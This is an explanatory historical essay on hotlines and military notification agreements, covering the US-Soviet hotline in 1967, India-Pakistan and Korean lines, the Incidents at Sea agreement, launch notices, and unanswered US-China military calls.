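The link between Moscow and Washington connected teleprinters, which type out what an operator far away is typing, rather than the red telephones usually shown in films. The original idea had been a telephone, but according to Simon and Simon, officials feared that live conversation would lead to hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslations, while written messages would give leaders time to think. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and each side supplied the other with four sets of machines for the alphabet it wrote in. The recipient did the translating, so it could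 always go back to the sender's exact words.

The main circuit ran by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). (The backup was a sensible precaution. A Finnish farmer once cut the cable with his plough.)

Each government prepared the keys for encrypting its own outgoing messages and delivered copies to the other side through its embassy. The keys were paper tapes of random characters. The sending machine combined each character of the message with the next one on the tape, and the receiving machine used an identical tape to reverse the operation. An eavesdropper cannot break this system as long as the tape is truly random, stays secret and is never used twice. The encoding machines were a commercially available Norwegian model, so the two governments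 could share a secure line without showing each other how their own ciphers worked.

The link opened on 30 August 1963. Operators tested it every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones. The first American test message was the sentence about the quick brown fox, which contains every letter of the alphabet. Later tests included passages of literature with no political meaning. Military translators and communications staff worked in shifts at the American terminal in the Pentagon.

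In 1971 the two sides agreed to add satellite circuits, which entered service in 1978. The *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* (Federation of American Scientists) required the old circuits to keep running until both sides agreed they were no longer needed. Fax machines replaced the teleprinters in the 1980s, and email followed in 2008. These changes did not fix a more basic weakness. Schelling had wanted enemies to be able to talk during a war to end it, but Miller quotes the strategist Desmond Ball's 1991 conclusion that the link would not survive a nuclear exchange.

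### The Six-Day War

On 5 June 1967 Israel attacked Egypt, which had expelled United Nations peacekeepers from the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's route to the Red Sea. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, the United States backed Israel, and each superpower feared that the other would join in. The hotline delivered its first substantive message at 7:59 that morning, Washington time, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, urged President Lyndon Johnson to use his influence with Israel. Robert McNamara, still defence secretary, later recalled his surprise at learning that the line ended at the Pentagon. He had to have it extended to the White House.

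The start was awkward in other ways too. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the recollections of Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, who helped with the messages in Washington. The Soviets asked more than once when Johnson would be at the machine, and would not begin without him. The American operators asked their Soviet counterparts how to address the premier, so Johnson's first message went to "Comrade Kosygin". Anatoly Dobrynin, who was in Moscow, later told Thompson that the Soviets had wondered whether the president was making fun of them.

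The two sides exchanged 20 messages in six days. Simon and Simon think the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, probably discussed most or all of Kosygin's. Johnson's advisers drafted his, and he approved them. The records in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* show how long some of the replies took:

| Message | Sent (Washington time) | Reply sent | Interval |
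|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June: Johnson proposes a ceasefire and withdrawal | about 10 a.m. | 6:07 p.m. | about 8 hours |
| 8 June: Kosygin demands an Israeli withdrawal | 9:48 a.m. | 12:01 p.m. | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 8 June: Johnson explains a flight of American aircraft | 11:17 a.m. | 12:20 p.m. | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| 10 June: Kosygin threatens military action | 8:48 a.m. | 9:39 a.m. | 51 minutes |
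| 10 June: Kosygin denies that Israel has stopped fighting | 9:44 a.m. | 10:58 a.m. | 1 hour 14 minutes |
| 10 June: Kosygin reports that Israel is still attacking | 11:31 a.m. | 11:58 a.m. | 27 minutes |

Kosygin's threat reached Johnson, in translation, 17 minutes after Moscow began sending it. Khrushchev's letter of October 1962 had taken eleven and a half hours. With the hotline, most of the delay came from people deciding what to say.

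The eight-hour gap on 6 June put Moscow at a disadvantage. Johnson had suggested that both governments support a ceasefire and a withdrawal behind the old armistice lines, which would have suited the Arab states. While Kosygin was considering this, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations agreed to a ceasefire with no withdrawal. According to Thompson, Johnson's advisers would probably have accepted the earlier terms, but they were delighted with the new ones and held Kosygin to them. Simon and Simon conclude from this war that a hotline is a poor channel for negotiation and works badly when ordinary diplomacy cannot keep up with it.

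The best-known success came on 8 June, after Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off the Sinai coast and killed 34 of the crew. The American Sixth Fleet ordered two aircraft carriers to launch eight armed planes. Soviet ships were shadowing the fleet, and Arab governments were accusing the United States of taking part in the war, so a Soviet officer who saw the planes heading for Egypt might have believed the accusation. Johnson wrote to Kosygin that the planes' "sole purpose" was to investigate and asked him to tell the proper parties. Kosygin replied that he had passed this on to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Thompson considered this a very successful use of the line and said it had made a big impression on the Russians.

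The Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a reprint of State Department records, suggests the success was smaller. Foy Kohler, who had been ambassador in Moscow during the missile crisis, had already telephoned the news to the Soviet embassy in Washington at 10:15 a.m., an hour before the hotline message left. The Sixth Fleet's commander had ordered the planes back at 10:40, so the flight Johnson was explaining was probably already on its way home. Johnson was also not entirely candid, because the pilots had had orders to destroy the attackers if necessary. The hotline was still worth using because it gave Kosygin the explanation quickly, in writing and in Johnson's name, while the embassy still had to report the phone call to Moscow.

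By Saturday 10 June Israel was pushing into Syria despite several ceasefire resolutions. Kosygin wrote that if the fighting did not stop "in the next few hours", Moscow would take an independent decision. He warned that this might lead to a clash and "a grave catastrophe", and that Moscow's actions could include military ones. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military". In *Memorandum for the Record*, Saunders recorded the CIA director Richard Helms's recollection that people at the White House meeting that followed spoke in the lowest voices he had ever heard in a meeting of that kind.

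Johnson's advisers worried that too polite an answer would look like backing down. He still sent a calm reply over the hotline, reporting Israeli assurances that the firing had stopped. To warn Moscow, he also approved McNamara's suggestion to turn the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. Helms had pointed out that Soviet submarines following the fleet would report the change of course at once.

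The reassurance did not work at first. Kosygin replied that he was in constant touch with Damascus and that Israel was still attacking. The United States could not reach the Syrian government, so Helms looked for friendly countries with embassies in Syria that could check. Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, told the Israeli ambassador that the information had better be correct, or "our credibility with the Russians would suffer". Tension eased later that morning as the fighting died down and the televised proceedings of the UN Security Council showed that Israel had accepted the UN's ceasefire arrangements. As in the earlier example of a false alarm, having something both sides could check helped a great deal.

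### Did it change the outcome?

Two weeks later Johnson praised Kosygin for opening the exchange, saying they had "managed to alleviate the situation". Historians are less sure that the hotline helped. Simon and Simon point out that it was not used from 12 May to 4 June, when a joint effort might have prevented the war, and that Moscow rejected every opportunity to negotiate during those weeks. Miller thinks the hotline intensified the crisis at one critical moment, on 10 June.

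Whether Kosygin's threat stopped the Israeli advance depends partly on what Moscow intended. Most historians of the war think the Soviet Union wanted to avoid fighting in it, but a revisionist minority thinks Moscow had planned to intervene. One revisionist argues in a History News Network essay that the hotline threat was a deterrent and that it worked. This argument has some support, since the American ambassador in Tel Aviv listed Washington's obvious anxiety among the reasons Israel stopped. But he also mentioned the mood in the Security Council and Israel's need to extricate its overextended forces in Syria. Washington had sent Israel an urgent appeal the night before the threat arrived, and by Saturday Israel had captured the Golan Heights, the high ground it wanted. The threat may have shortened the fighting by some hours, but there is little evidence that it did more.

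Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, make a more ambitious case for the link. They note that leaders kept using the hotline even though ordinary diplomatic communications were at least as fast by the late 1960s. They argue that leaders chose it because using it invites the other leader to act as if the two trusted each other until the crisis ends. They expect this to work only if both leaders regard the situation as a crisis and keep the exchange private between themselves. The theory would explain why Kosygin asked whether Johnson was in the room. But they tested it only on the crises of 1967 and 1973, which both ended well, so they cannot show that the outcomes would have been worse without the hotline. The theory also fits poorly with the threat of 10 June, since a threat is an unlikely way to invite trust.

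### Threats and later messages

Simon and Simon count 11 known Cold War episodes in which either side used the hotline, beginning with the Six-Day War. Several had little to do with preventing an accident. During the war between India and Pakistan in December 1971, President Richard Nixon warned Moscow that "time is of the essence to avoid consequences neither of us want". Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, wrote in his memoirs that he had helped draft the message to "keep up the pressure". Jimmy Carter used the line in March 1977 to try to move arms control talks along. He later claimed to have used it again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, to send the toughest message of his presidency.

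In the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used the hotline on 23 October to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. His far more dangerous message came the next night, in a letter that Dobrynin, still the Soviet ambassador in Washington, read to Kissinger over an ordinary telephone. Brezhnev proposed that the superpowers send troops to Egypt together and warned that he might otherwise have to consider acting alone. The Americans put their forces worldwide on a higher state of nuclear alert before replying. They also pressed Israel to stop, and the crisis passed when the Security Council created a peacekeeping force without superpower troops. Both governments could communicate well by then, but each was worried about what the other meant to do.

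President Barack Obama reportedly used the hotline in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about Russian interference in the American election. In November 2024, almost three years into the war in Ukraine, the Kremlin's spokesman said that the secure line between the American and Russian presidents still existed but was not in use.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have two main lines. Miller describes one between their foreign ministries, agreed in 2004 for nuclear dangers, which other analysts have called moribund. The other connects the two armies' directors general of military operations, the officers who run each army's day-to-day activity. It dates from the aftermath of the 1971 war, and for decades the two headquarters have normally used it every week. In February 2021 the directors agreed over this line to observe the ceasefire in Kashmir strictly, and the shelling there, which had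 been very heavy in 2020, almost stopped. (Secret talks between more senior officials had probably prepared the agreement.)

The line's biggest test came in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India bombed targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire for four days. On 10 May the Pakistani director called his Indian counterpart at 3:35 p.m. Indian time, and they agreed to stop all fighting on land, at sea and in the air at 5 p.m. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire held. The two officers spoke again on 12 May.

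Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the ceasefire. President Donald Trump announced it before either government did and said the United States had mediated it. Pakistan thanked him, while India insisted that the two armies had settled it directly. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, later told parliament that other governments had called to say Pakistan was ready to stop, and that India had replied that the request must come through the military hotline. If so, the hotline probably did not produce the decision to stop, but it gave both sides an acceptable way to agree to it and let two officers whose forces would obey them set an exact time. It also let India deny that it had given in to a mediator.

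The accident of 9 March 2022 was much closer to what hotlines are meant for. During maintenance, India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which landed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody. Pakistan's military announced the incident the next evening and demanded an explanation. India publicly admitted the mistake on 11 March, and Pakistani officials complained that nobody in India had used a hotline to tell them.

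The missile spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace, so a call could hardly have arrived before it landed. The danger came in the hours afterwards, when Pakistan had to decide what the launch meant. India may have stayed silent because it was still finding out what had happened, or because it was embarrassed. Either way, a hotline was available, and this was the kind of accident that needed explaining. Relations were fairly calm that week, but the same launch during the fighting in May 2025 would have been far more dangerous.

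### The two Koreas

North and South Korea opened their first line in 1971. According to Miller, they used it daily for routine business whenever relations allowed, unlike the Moscow link, which leaders kept for emergencies. This made the Korean lines useful, but it also let the North send a signal by not answering.

North Korea has stopped answering its hotlines with South Korea many times. In February 2016 it cut the lines after the South closed a jointly run industrial park, and for almost two years people on the southern side sometimes had to shout messages across the border with a megaphone. The North answered again in January 2018, shortly before the Winter Olympics in the South. It stopped in June 2020 over propaganda leaflets that activists were sending north by balloon, and a week later it blew up the two governments' liaison office. It resumed the calls in July 2021, dropped them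 two weeks later over American and South Korean military exercises, and resumed them that October.

North Korea stopped answering again on 7 April 2023, and in late 2025 the South Korean government was still calling for the lines to be restored. A separate telephone line between the North Korean army and the American-led United Nations Command has stayed open, though the North does not always respond on it. In July 2025 the South wanted to send home six North Koreans whose boats had drifted into its waters. It had the UN Command announce the time and place, and heard nothing back. North Korean vessels were waiting when the South's ships brought the six to the sea border, so the North had evidently received the message. A government can receive a warning without replying, but the sender then cannot know whether the warning arrived.

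Hotlines have failed worst when relations were worst, which is when a misunderstanding would matter most. The same quarrels explain both the cut lines and the crises, so this pattern doesn't show that cutting a line causes a crisis. So far, the loss of contact has not led to war.

### The call that Beijing refused

In 1969 the Soviet Union and China still had a direct telephone line from their alliance in the 1950s. That March their troops fought over Zhenbao, a small island in the river between them that the Soviets called Damansky, and dozens of soldiers died. On 21 March the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone the Chinese leadership. The Chinese operator called him a revisionist, a serious insult among communists, and refused to connect him. The next day the Chinese foreign ministry told the Soviets that a telephone conversation was unsuitable given the state of relations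 and that they should use diplomatic channels. Mao Zedong told his officials to prepare for diplomatic negotiations, so he was apparently willing to talk but did not want to take Kosygin's call.

Things got worse over the summer. Another deadly clash took place in Xinjiang in August, and a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear installations. In September Kosygin went to Hanoi for the funeral of the Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh and asked to see the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, on his way home. China agreed only after he had reached Soviet Central Asia, so he turned round and flew to Beijing, where he and Zhou talked at the airport for more than three hours on 11 September. They agreed that both sides should leave the border as it was, avoid armed clashes and begin negotiations, which opened in October.

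The meeting helped, since the serious fighting did not resume, but the Chinese leaders still had little confidence in Soviet intentions. In October they feared that Moscow would use the arrival of its negotiators as cover for a surprise attack, so they left Beijing and put their forces on alert. They had reason to be suspicious, because a government planning such an attack would also have sent its premier to talk about peace.

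### When a line helped

The more successful calls connected people who could act on what they heard. India's and Pakistan's directors of military operations could order their own troops to stop firing, and Kosygin could get word to Nasser. The listener also needs to be sure who is speaking. During the attacks on Mumbai in November 2008, a man pretending to be India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war, and Pakistan put its air force on alert. The hoaxer used an ordinary telephone, and a dedicated line with known officers at each end would make such a hoax much harder.

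A hotline also works better if both sides have agreed beforehand what it is for. Miller cites reports that in 2017 American and Russian officers directing air operations over Syria spoke up to ten or twelve times a day. Their governments supported opposite sides in the war, but the officers only had to keep their aircraft apart, so they had little to argue about. That April the Americans used the line to warn Russian troops before firing missiles at a Syrian air base. Moscow was furious and announced that it was suspending the arrangement, but the calls continued that summer. The leaders' hotline was never limited to such a narrow purpose, so Kosygin and Nixon could use it to make threats.

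No hotline design can make a government answer, as Kosygin found in 1969 and as American officials have often found when calling Beijing. India's director of military operations, Rajiv Ghai, said he tried to reach his Pakistani counterpart just after the first strikes of 7 May 2025 to explain them, but the Pakistanis brusquely turned him down and told him to expect a severe response. Pakistan called India three days later, after it had carried out that response and India had heavily attacked its air bases.

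## Can routine warnings and rules outlast bad relations?

A hotline is useful only if one government decides to call and the other decides to answer. Rules of conduct and routine notifications depend less on such decisions, because officers follow the rules and send the notifications as part of their daily work. Several of these arrangements have survived invasions and the collapse of arms treaties. It is harder to show how many accidents they have prevented.

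### Collisions and mock attacks

The Soviet Union built an ocean-going navy in the 1960s, and its ships began to follow and harass American ones. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, describe Soviet crews who disrupted exercises, pushed other vessels aside and shone lights and lasers at their bridges to blind the people steering. They add that the United States also behaved this way. Aircraft from both countries flew low over ships and practised attacking them, and a captain who saw a bomber approaching had to guess whether it was practising or attacking.

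The American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with two Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on successive days in May 1967. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber crashed off Norway after flying dangerously low over the aircraft carrier USS *Essex*. In November 1970 a Soviet destroyer shadowing the British carrier HMS *Ark Royal* in the Mediterranean crossed its path at night, and two Soviet sailors died in the collision.

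Washington had proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in the month of the *Ark Royal* collision. Naval officers did most of the negotiating, in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, says they needed only two sessions of nine days each because they discussed practical matters and avoided political attention. They disagreed mainly about whether to set a fixed minimum distance between the two sides' ships and aircraft. The Soviets wanted one, but the Americans thought no single figure would suit every situation, and the final text doesn't include one.

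John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It applies to the high seas and the air above them. Captains must follow the international rules for avoiding collisions and stay out of the other side's formations. The Federation of American Scientists notes that ships on surveillance must also keep a safe distance from whatever they are watching. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, and pilots may not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them.

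The agreement also gave the two navies special signals, such as one for a carrier about to launch aircraft. Each side must give three to five days' public warning of anything at sea that might endanger ships or planes. The warning marks out an area to avoid, but the side issuing it need not disclose that the danger is a missile.

The agreement sets no penalty for a captain who breaks the rules. The other navy complains to his country's naval attaché, and delegations from both navies meet once a year to review the complaints.

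### The meeting after Afghanistan

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 put the yearly meeting in doubt. The following April, the US Navy sent a landing ship, the USS *Harlan County*, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, and accused Soviet ships and aircraft near it of breaking the rules six times in eight days. Two more incidents followed. The historian David Winkler recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) that the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting, due in Moscow on 12 May.

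A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponing the review. He said that if the Americans did so, the Soviets could claim that the United States had breached the agreement and that the two sides would have to renegotiate it. The review was also the place to seek redress for violations, so the Navy needed it more after the *Harlan County* incidents. He won the argument, and the Americans went to Moscow.

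The Americans showed their displeasure by refusing most of the hospitality, including lavish entertainment outside the capital. This offended their hosts, who kept pointing out that it was not the Soviet Navy that had invaded Afghanistan. The meetings of 1981 to 1983 were similarly austere, but Winkler describes them as cordial. Refusing hospitality was a sensible form of protest because Washington could keep the meeting where it raised its complaints.

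The agreement was also easy to keep in force. It renews itself every three years unless one side withdraws, and it did not require either navy to give up ships. Officers on both sides had a professional interest in preventing ramming. According to Alberque and colleagues, the two navies have skipped the annual meeting only in 1994, 2004 and 2014.

### Did the agreement make the sea safer?

Public counts of incidents are rough, but one often-repeated estimate is that incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year after the agreement. Even if this is right, the agreement may not have caused all of the fall. The agreement began during détente, when both governments wanted better relations and may have ordered their captains to behave better anyway. But the Soviet fleet kept growing in the 1970s and met American ships more often, so the risk in each encounter may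 have fallen more than the total number of incidents did.

John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's Navy secretary, offered better evidence in 1983. He told reporters that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed their own procedures after the Soviets complained about how American fighters approached their bombers. Détente cannot explain these changes, because relations were dreadful by then. Lehman was a hawk who wanted a much larger fleet to confront the Soviets, so he had little reason to flatter them. His account links specific complaints to changes in behaviour, though it doesn't show how many collisions those changes prevented.

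Some dangerous encounters fell outside the rules. In March 1984 a Soviet submarine came up in the path of the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* in the Sea of Japan and collided with it. The agreement barely covers submerged submarines. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones off Crimea, in waters that Moscow regarded as its own. The agreement covers only the high seas, and the underlying dispute was over whether foreign warships had a right to pass through such waters. The two governments settled the question in 1989 by publishing a common interpretation of the law.

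The agreement is also weak against deliberate intimidation. The U.S. Naval Institute describes how two Russian attack jets made close, low passes over the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic in April 2016. A rule can stop a pilot from frightening a ship's crew by mistake or on his own initiative, but it helps much less when his government wants the crew frightened.

Other countries evidently thought the idea worth copying. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members with such agreements. The United States and China later made maritime arrangements of their own.

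### How a launch notice travels

Warner became a senator, and in 1983 he and Senator Sam Nunn led a working group that proposed "crisis control centres" in Washington and Moscow. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 to study the idea. In September 1987 their governments signed an agreement to create the more modest Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The centers mostly exchange routine notifications, and leaders still have the hotline for emergencies.

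The two governments agreed on the most important type of notice on 31 May 1988. Each side must tell the other at least 24 hours before it launches an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile or its warheads will land. For a submarine, the launch area can be a general stretch of ocean, so the notice doesn't reveal the vessel's exact position. Each notice is valid for four days, so a short delay does not require another message.

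A watch officer enters these details in an agreed format and sends them over a dedicated link to the other centre, where officers translate the message and pass it on. According to the U.S. State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*, the American staff work in three eight-hour shifts, follow written procedures for each message and must always have a qualified Russian speaker on duty. The link first used fax machines. In the mid-1990s, the two sides agreed to replace them with a system for sending scanned files.

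The number of messages has varied with the number of agreements. The Federation of American Scientists reports 1,800 messages between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1988, and 15,000 notifications in 1997, when the American centre also had links with many other countries. Under New START, the 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, the two centres exchanged more than 5,000 notifications between February 2011 and October 2013, or nearly 1,900 a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Centers of Attention*.

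A launch notice is unusually good evidence because the recipient can check it. If the United States announces that one missile will fly from California to a point near the Marshall Islands, radars and satellites will soon show whether it does. An attacker could announce a test as cover, but a notice of one missile heading for the Pacific would not explain hundreds heading for Russia. In the earlier example of a false alarm, a checkable explanation lowered the estimated chance of attack far more than a telephone call did. A launch notice also provides that explanation before the alarm.

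Still, nobody can count the wars these messages prevented, because when a test causes no alarm, there is no way to know whether it would have done so without the message.

### The rocket that Norway had announced

On 25 January 1995, scientists in northern Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They saw an object rise from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, where American submarines could operate, and shed its stages as a missile would. Alberque and colleagues say Russian officers took it for an attack with American submarine-launched missiles.

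The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the Russians could see that the rocket was heading away from them, towards the Arctic island of Spitsbergen. Specialists disagree about how close this came to disaster. Some doubt that Russian commanders would have answered a single rocket with a nuclear strike. Relations with Washington were also fairly good, so the radar picture was much less frightening than it would have been in October 1962.

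A government can send a warning as promised without it reaching the people who need it. The 1988 agreement did not cover this launch, because the rocket was Norwegian and was not one of the types of ballistic missile the agreement lists. The notice therefore went through ordinary diplomatic channels, and apparently nobody checked that it had reached the radar operators.

Washington and Moscow tried to fix the problem by sharing sensor data. For a few weeks around 1 January 2000, Russian officers sat beside Americans at a base in Colorado in case computers that misread the date produced false alarms. That June the two governments agreed to build a permanent centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would compare early-warning data around the clock. A second agreement, in December, would have extended launch notices to space rockets and many shorter-range missiles. The centre never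 opened. The two sides argued about missile defence, money, legal liability and taxes, and they abandoned the project after Russia violated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined notification agreements last and that broad, intrusive ones tend to fail. The American and Russian record fits this well, but the joint centre, which never opened, would have filled a gap by putting Russian officers next to people who could explain what they were seeing. The radar crews had no such help in 1995.

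### Lists of places not to bomb

India and Pakistan promised in December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Every 1 January, through diplomats in both capitals, they exchange lists with the facilities' coordinates so that each knows which places the promise covers. The exchanges began in 1992 and have continued through several crises. The 35th in a row, on 1 January 2026, came less than eight months after the two countries bombed each other's territory.

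The lists are secret, and no inspector checks that they are complete. Each government reportedly suspected the other of leaving out a uranium enrichment plant in the first exchange. The arrangement probably survives partly because each government only has to hand over a document once a year and can leave its most sensitive sites off it. Neither side is known to have attacked a listed facility, but both would have strong reasons to avoid spreading radiation across the border even without the lists. The coordinates do at least help an air force avoid hitting a reactor by mistake.

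Their agreement on missile tests, signed in October 2005, is more demanding. Each country must give at least 72 hours' notice before a five-day period in which it plans to test a ballistic missile. Test missiles may not fly within 40 kilometres of the border or land within 75 kilometres of it. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, such as the BrahMos that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022, or missiles launched from submerged submarines. It also allows several launches in one period, which Alberque and colleagues think could deepen fears that a test is cover for a surprise attack. They found that compliance has been patchy, with each side complaining that the other failed to announce tests.

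### Chernobyl and the duty to tell

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. Moscow did not tell its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, set off a radiation alarm, and the Swedes first suspected a leak of their own. When the wind direction suggested a Soviet source, Swedish diplomats asked Moscow whether there had been an accident, and officials there said they knew of none. That evening Soviet television broadcast a brief announcement. Gorbachev did not address the country about the accident until 14 May.

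Governments then quickly agreed on new rules. Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it took effect a month later. If radioactive material from an accident has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that matter for safety, the state must notify the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA. It must say at once what happened, when and where, and then supply the information others need to protect people. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

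The Soviet side accepted the duty but rejected compulsory outside rulings on disputes. In a declaration published by the IAEA, the Byelorussian Soviet republic, where much of the fallout had landed, promised to observe the convention from the day it signed. It refused to let another state take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice without its consent.

The convention still relies on the responsible state to report an accident. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at the Mayak plant, but Russia denied responsibility and no country reported an accident. The amounts were too small to endanger people in Europe, so it is unclear whether the convention applied. In both 1986 and 2017, other countries detected the release with their own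 instruments. Such monitoring probably encourages honesty as much as the legal duty does, since a government gains little from hiding a release that its neighbours can detect.

### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no binding limit on their long-range nuclear weapons. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing the main limits for a year, but Washington never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. His promise did not include inspections, which had stopped years before.

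Most of the treaty's messages had also stopped by then. New START had required each side to notify the other when missiles and bombers moved or changed status, and to exchange data regularly. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending the notices and data, and the United States began withholding its own notices that June.

Notices of missile launches continued. In May 1988 the negotiators had moved them from the strategic arms treaty they were working on to a separate agreement with no end date, so they did not lapse with any later treaty. A 1989 agreement also remains in force, under which each side gives 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year involving heavy bombers.

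Russia even used the risk reduction link during its war in Ukraine. In November 2024 it warned the United States before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said the warning came 30 minutes before the launch, far less than the 24 hours required for a test. The warning did not protect the people of Dnipro, but it served an interest both governments shared. American sensors would detect a large missile that could carry nuclear warheads, and Washington needed to know that this was not the start of a nuclear war.

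Since the treaty expired, Russian officials have said that the remaining arrangements still work. In June 2026 the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the agreements on missile launches and large strategic exercises were still in place and that the hotlines were operating (Куницына, *Рябков заявил о сохранении элементов стратегической стабильности с США*). In August the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give a day's notice of such launches, after a Chinese submarine test that Washington said Beijing had announced only hours ahead. The Russian foreign ministry dismissed the appeal but said that Moscow and Washington already exchanged these notices (RT, *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет*, 2026). Both reports come from Russian state outlets, but the claim is plausible, because Washington would know if the notices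 had stopped and has not said so.

The messages have led to little else. Ryabkov said in October that the two countries had no arms control dialogue beyond occasional meetings on the margins of other events, according to RIA Novosti's *У России и США нет диалога по контролю над вооружениями, заявил Рябков* (2026). The channel needs little political goodwill, but it does need an office, a budget and night staff who read Russian. A bill before Congress, described by the Congressional Research Service, would write the American centre into law, making it harder for a future administration to close.

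## Why have military calls between Washington and Beijing gone unanswered?

The United States and China have two secure telephone lines and a programme of regular meetings, but nothing like the round-the-clock link that carries American and Russian launch notices. Since 1999, Chinese leaders and officers have several times refused a call or cancelled meetings when relations were at their worst. The problem was that Beijing has usually wanted a crisis line less than Washington has, not that the equipment failed. Some of Beijing's reasons are better than American officials tend to admit.

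### The channels

The two governments set up their main channels in three bursts:

| Channel | Agreed | Who uses it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | January 1998 | Defence officials and naval officers | Regular meetings about safety at sea and in the air above it |
| Presidential line | April 1998 | The two presidents | Urgent conversations between leaders |
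| Defence telephone link | February 2008 | Defence ministers and other senior officials | Secure calls about incidents and misunderstandings |
| Memorandum on major military activities | November 2014 | The two defence ministries | Voluntary notice of new defence policies, and invitations to watch exercises |
| Memorandum on air and maritime encounters | November 2014 | Ships' captains and, since 2015, pilots | Rules for meeting safely |

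President Bill Clinton first used the presidential line in May 1998, to talk to Jiang Zemin about India's nuclear tests. A year later American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia and killed three Chinese journalists. Clinton wrote in his memoirs that he called Jiang to apologise and that Jiang would not take the call. They spoke a week after the bombing.

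The maritime agreement followed an encounter in the Yellow Sea in October 1994, when the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* tracked a Chinese nuclear submarine and China sent up fighters. It commits the two sides to meet and discuss such events, but it does not cover how captains or pilots should behave. The second 2014 memorandum covers this, drawing on existing international rules for avoiding collisions. Under its 2015 annex, pilots should refrain from uncivil language and unfriendly gestures. Neither 2014 memorandum is legally binding.

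In practice, calls on the defence telephone are arranged in advance. One side's staff request a conversation, and the other side's staff propose a time, refuse or do not reply. Kurt Campbell, then President Joe Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline had "rung in an empty room" for hours on the few occasions when Americans had tried it.

### The collision off Hainan

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane with 24 people aboard collided with a Chinese fighter about 110 kilometres from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed at a military airfield on Hainan without permission, and the Chinese detained its crew. The Americans said Wang had flown too close, while the Chinese said the bigger plane had turned into him.

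Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador in Beijing, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers, but by American accounts his embassy could not get them to answer the phone. He first met a Chinese official, an assistant foreign minister, about twelve hours after the collision. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, said later that month that it was sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone when very difficult issues arose.

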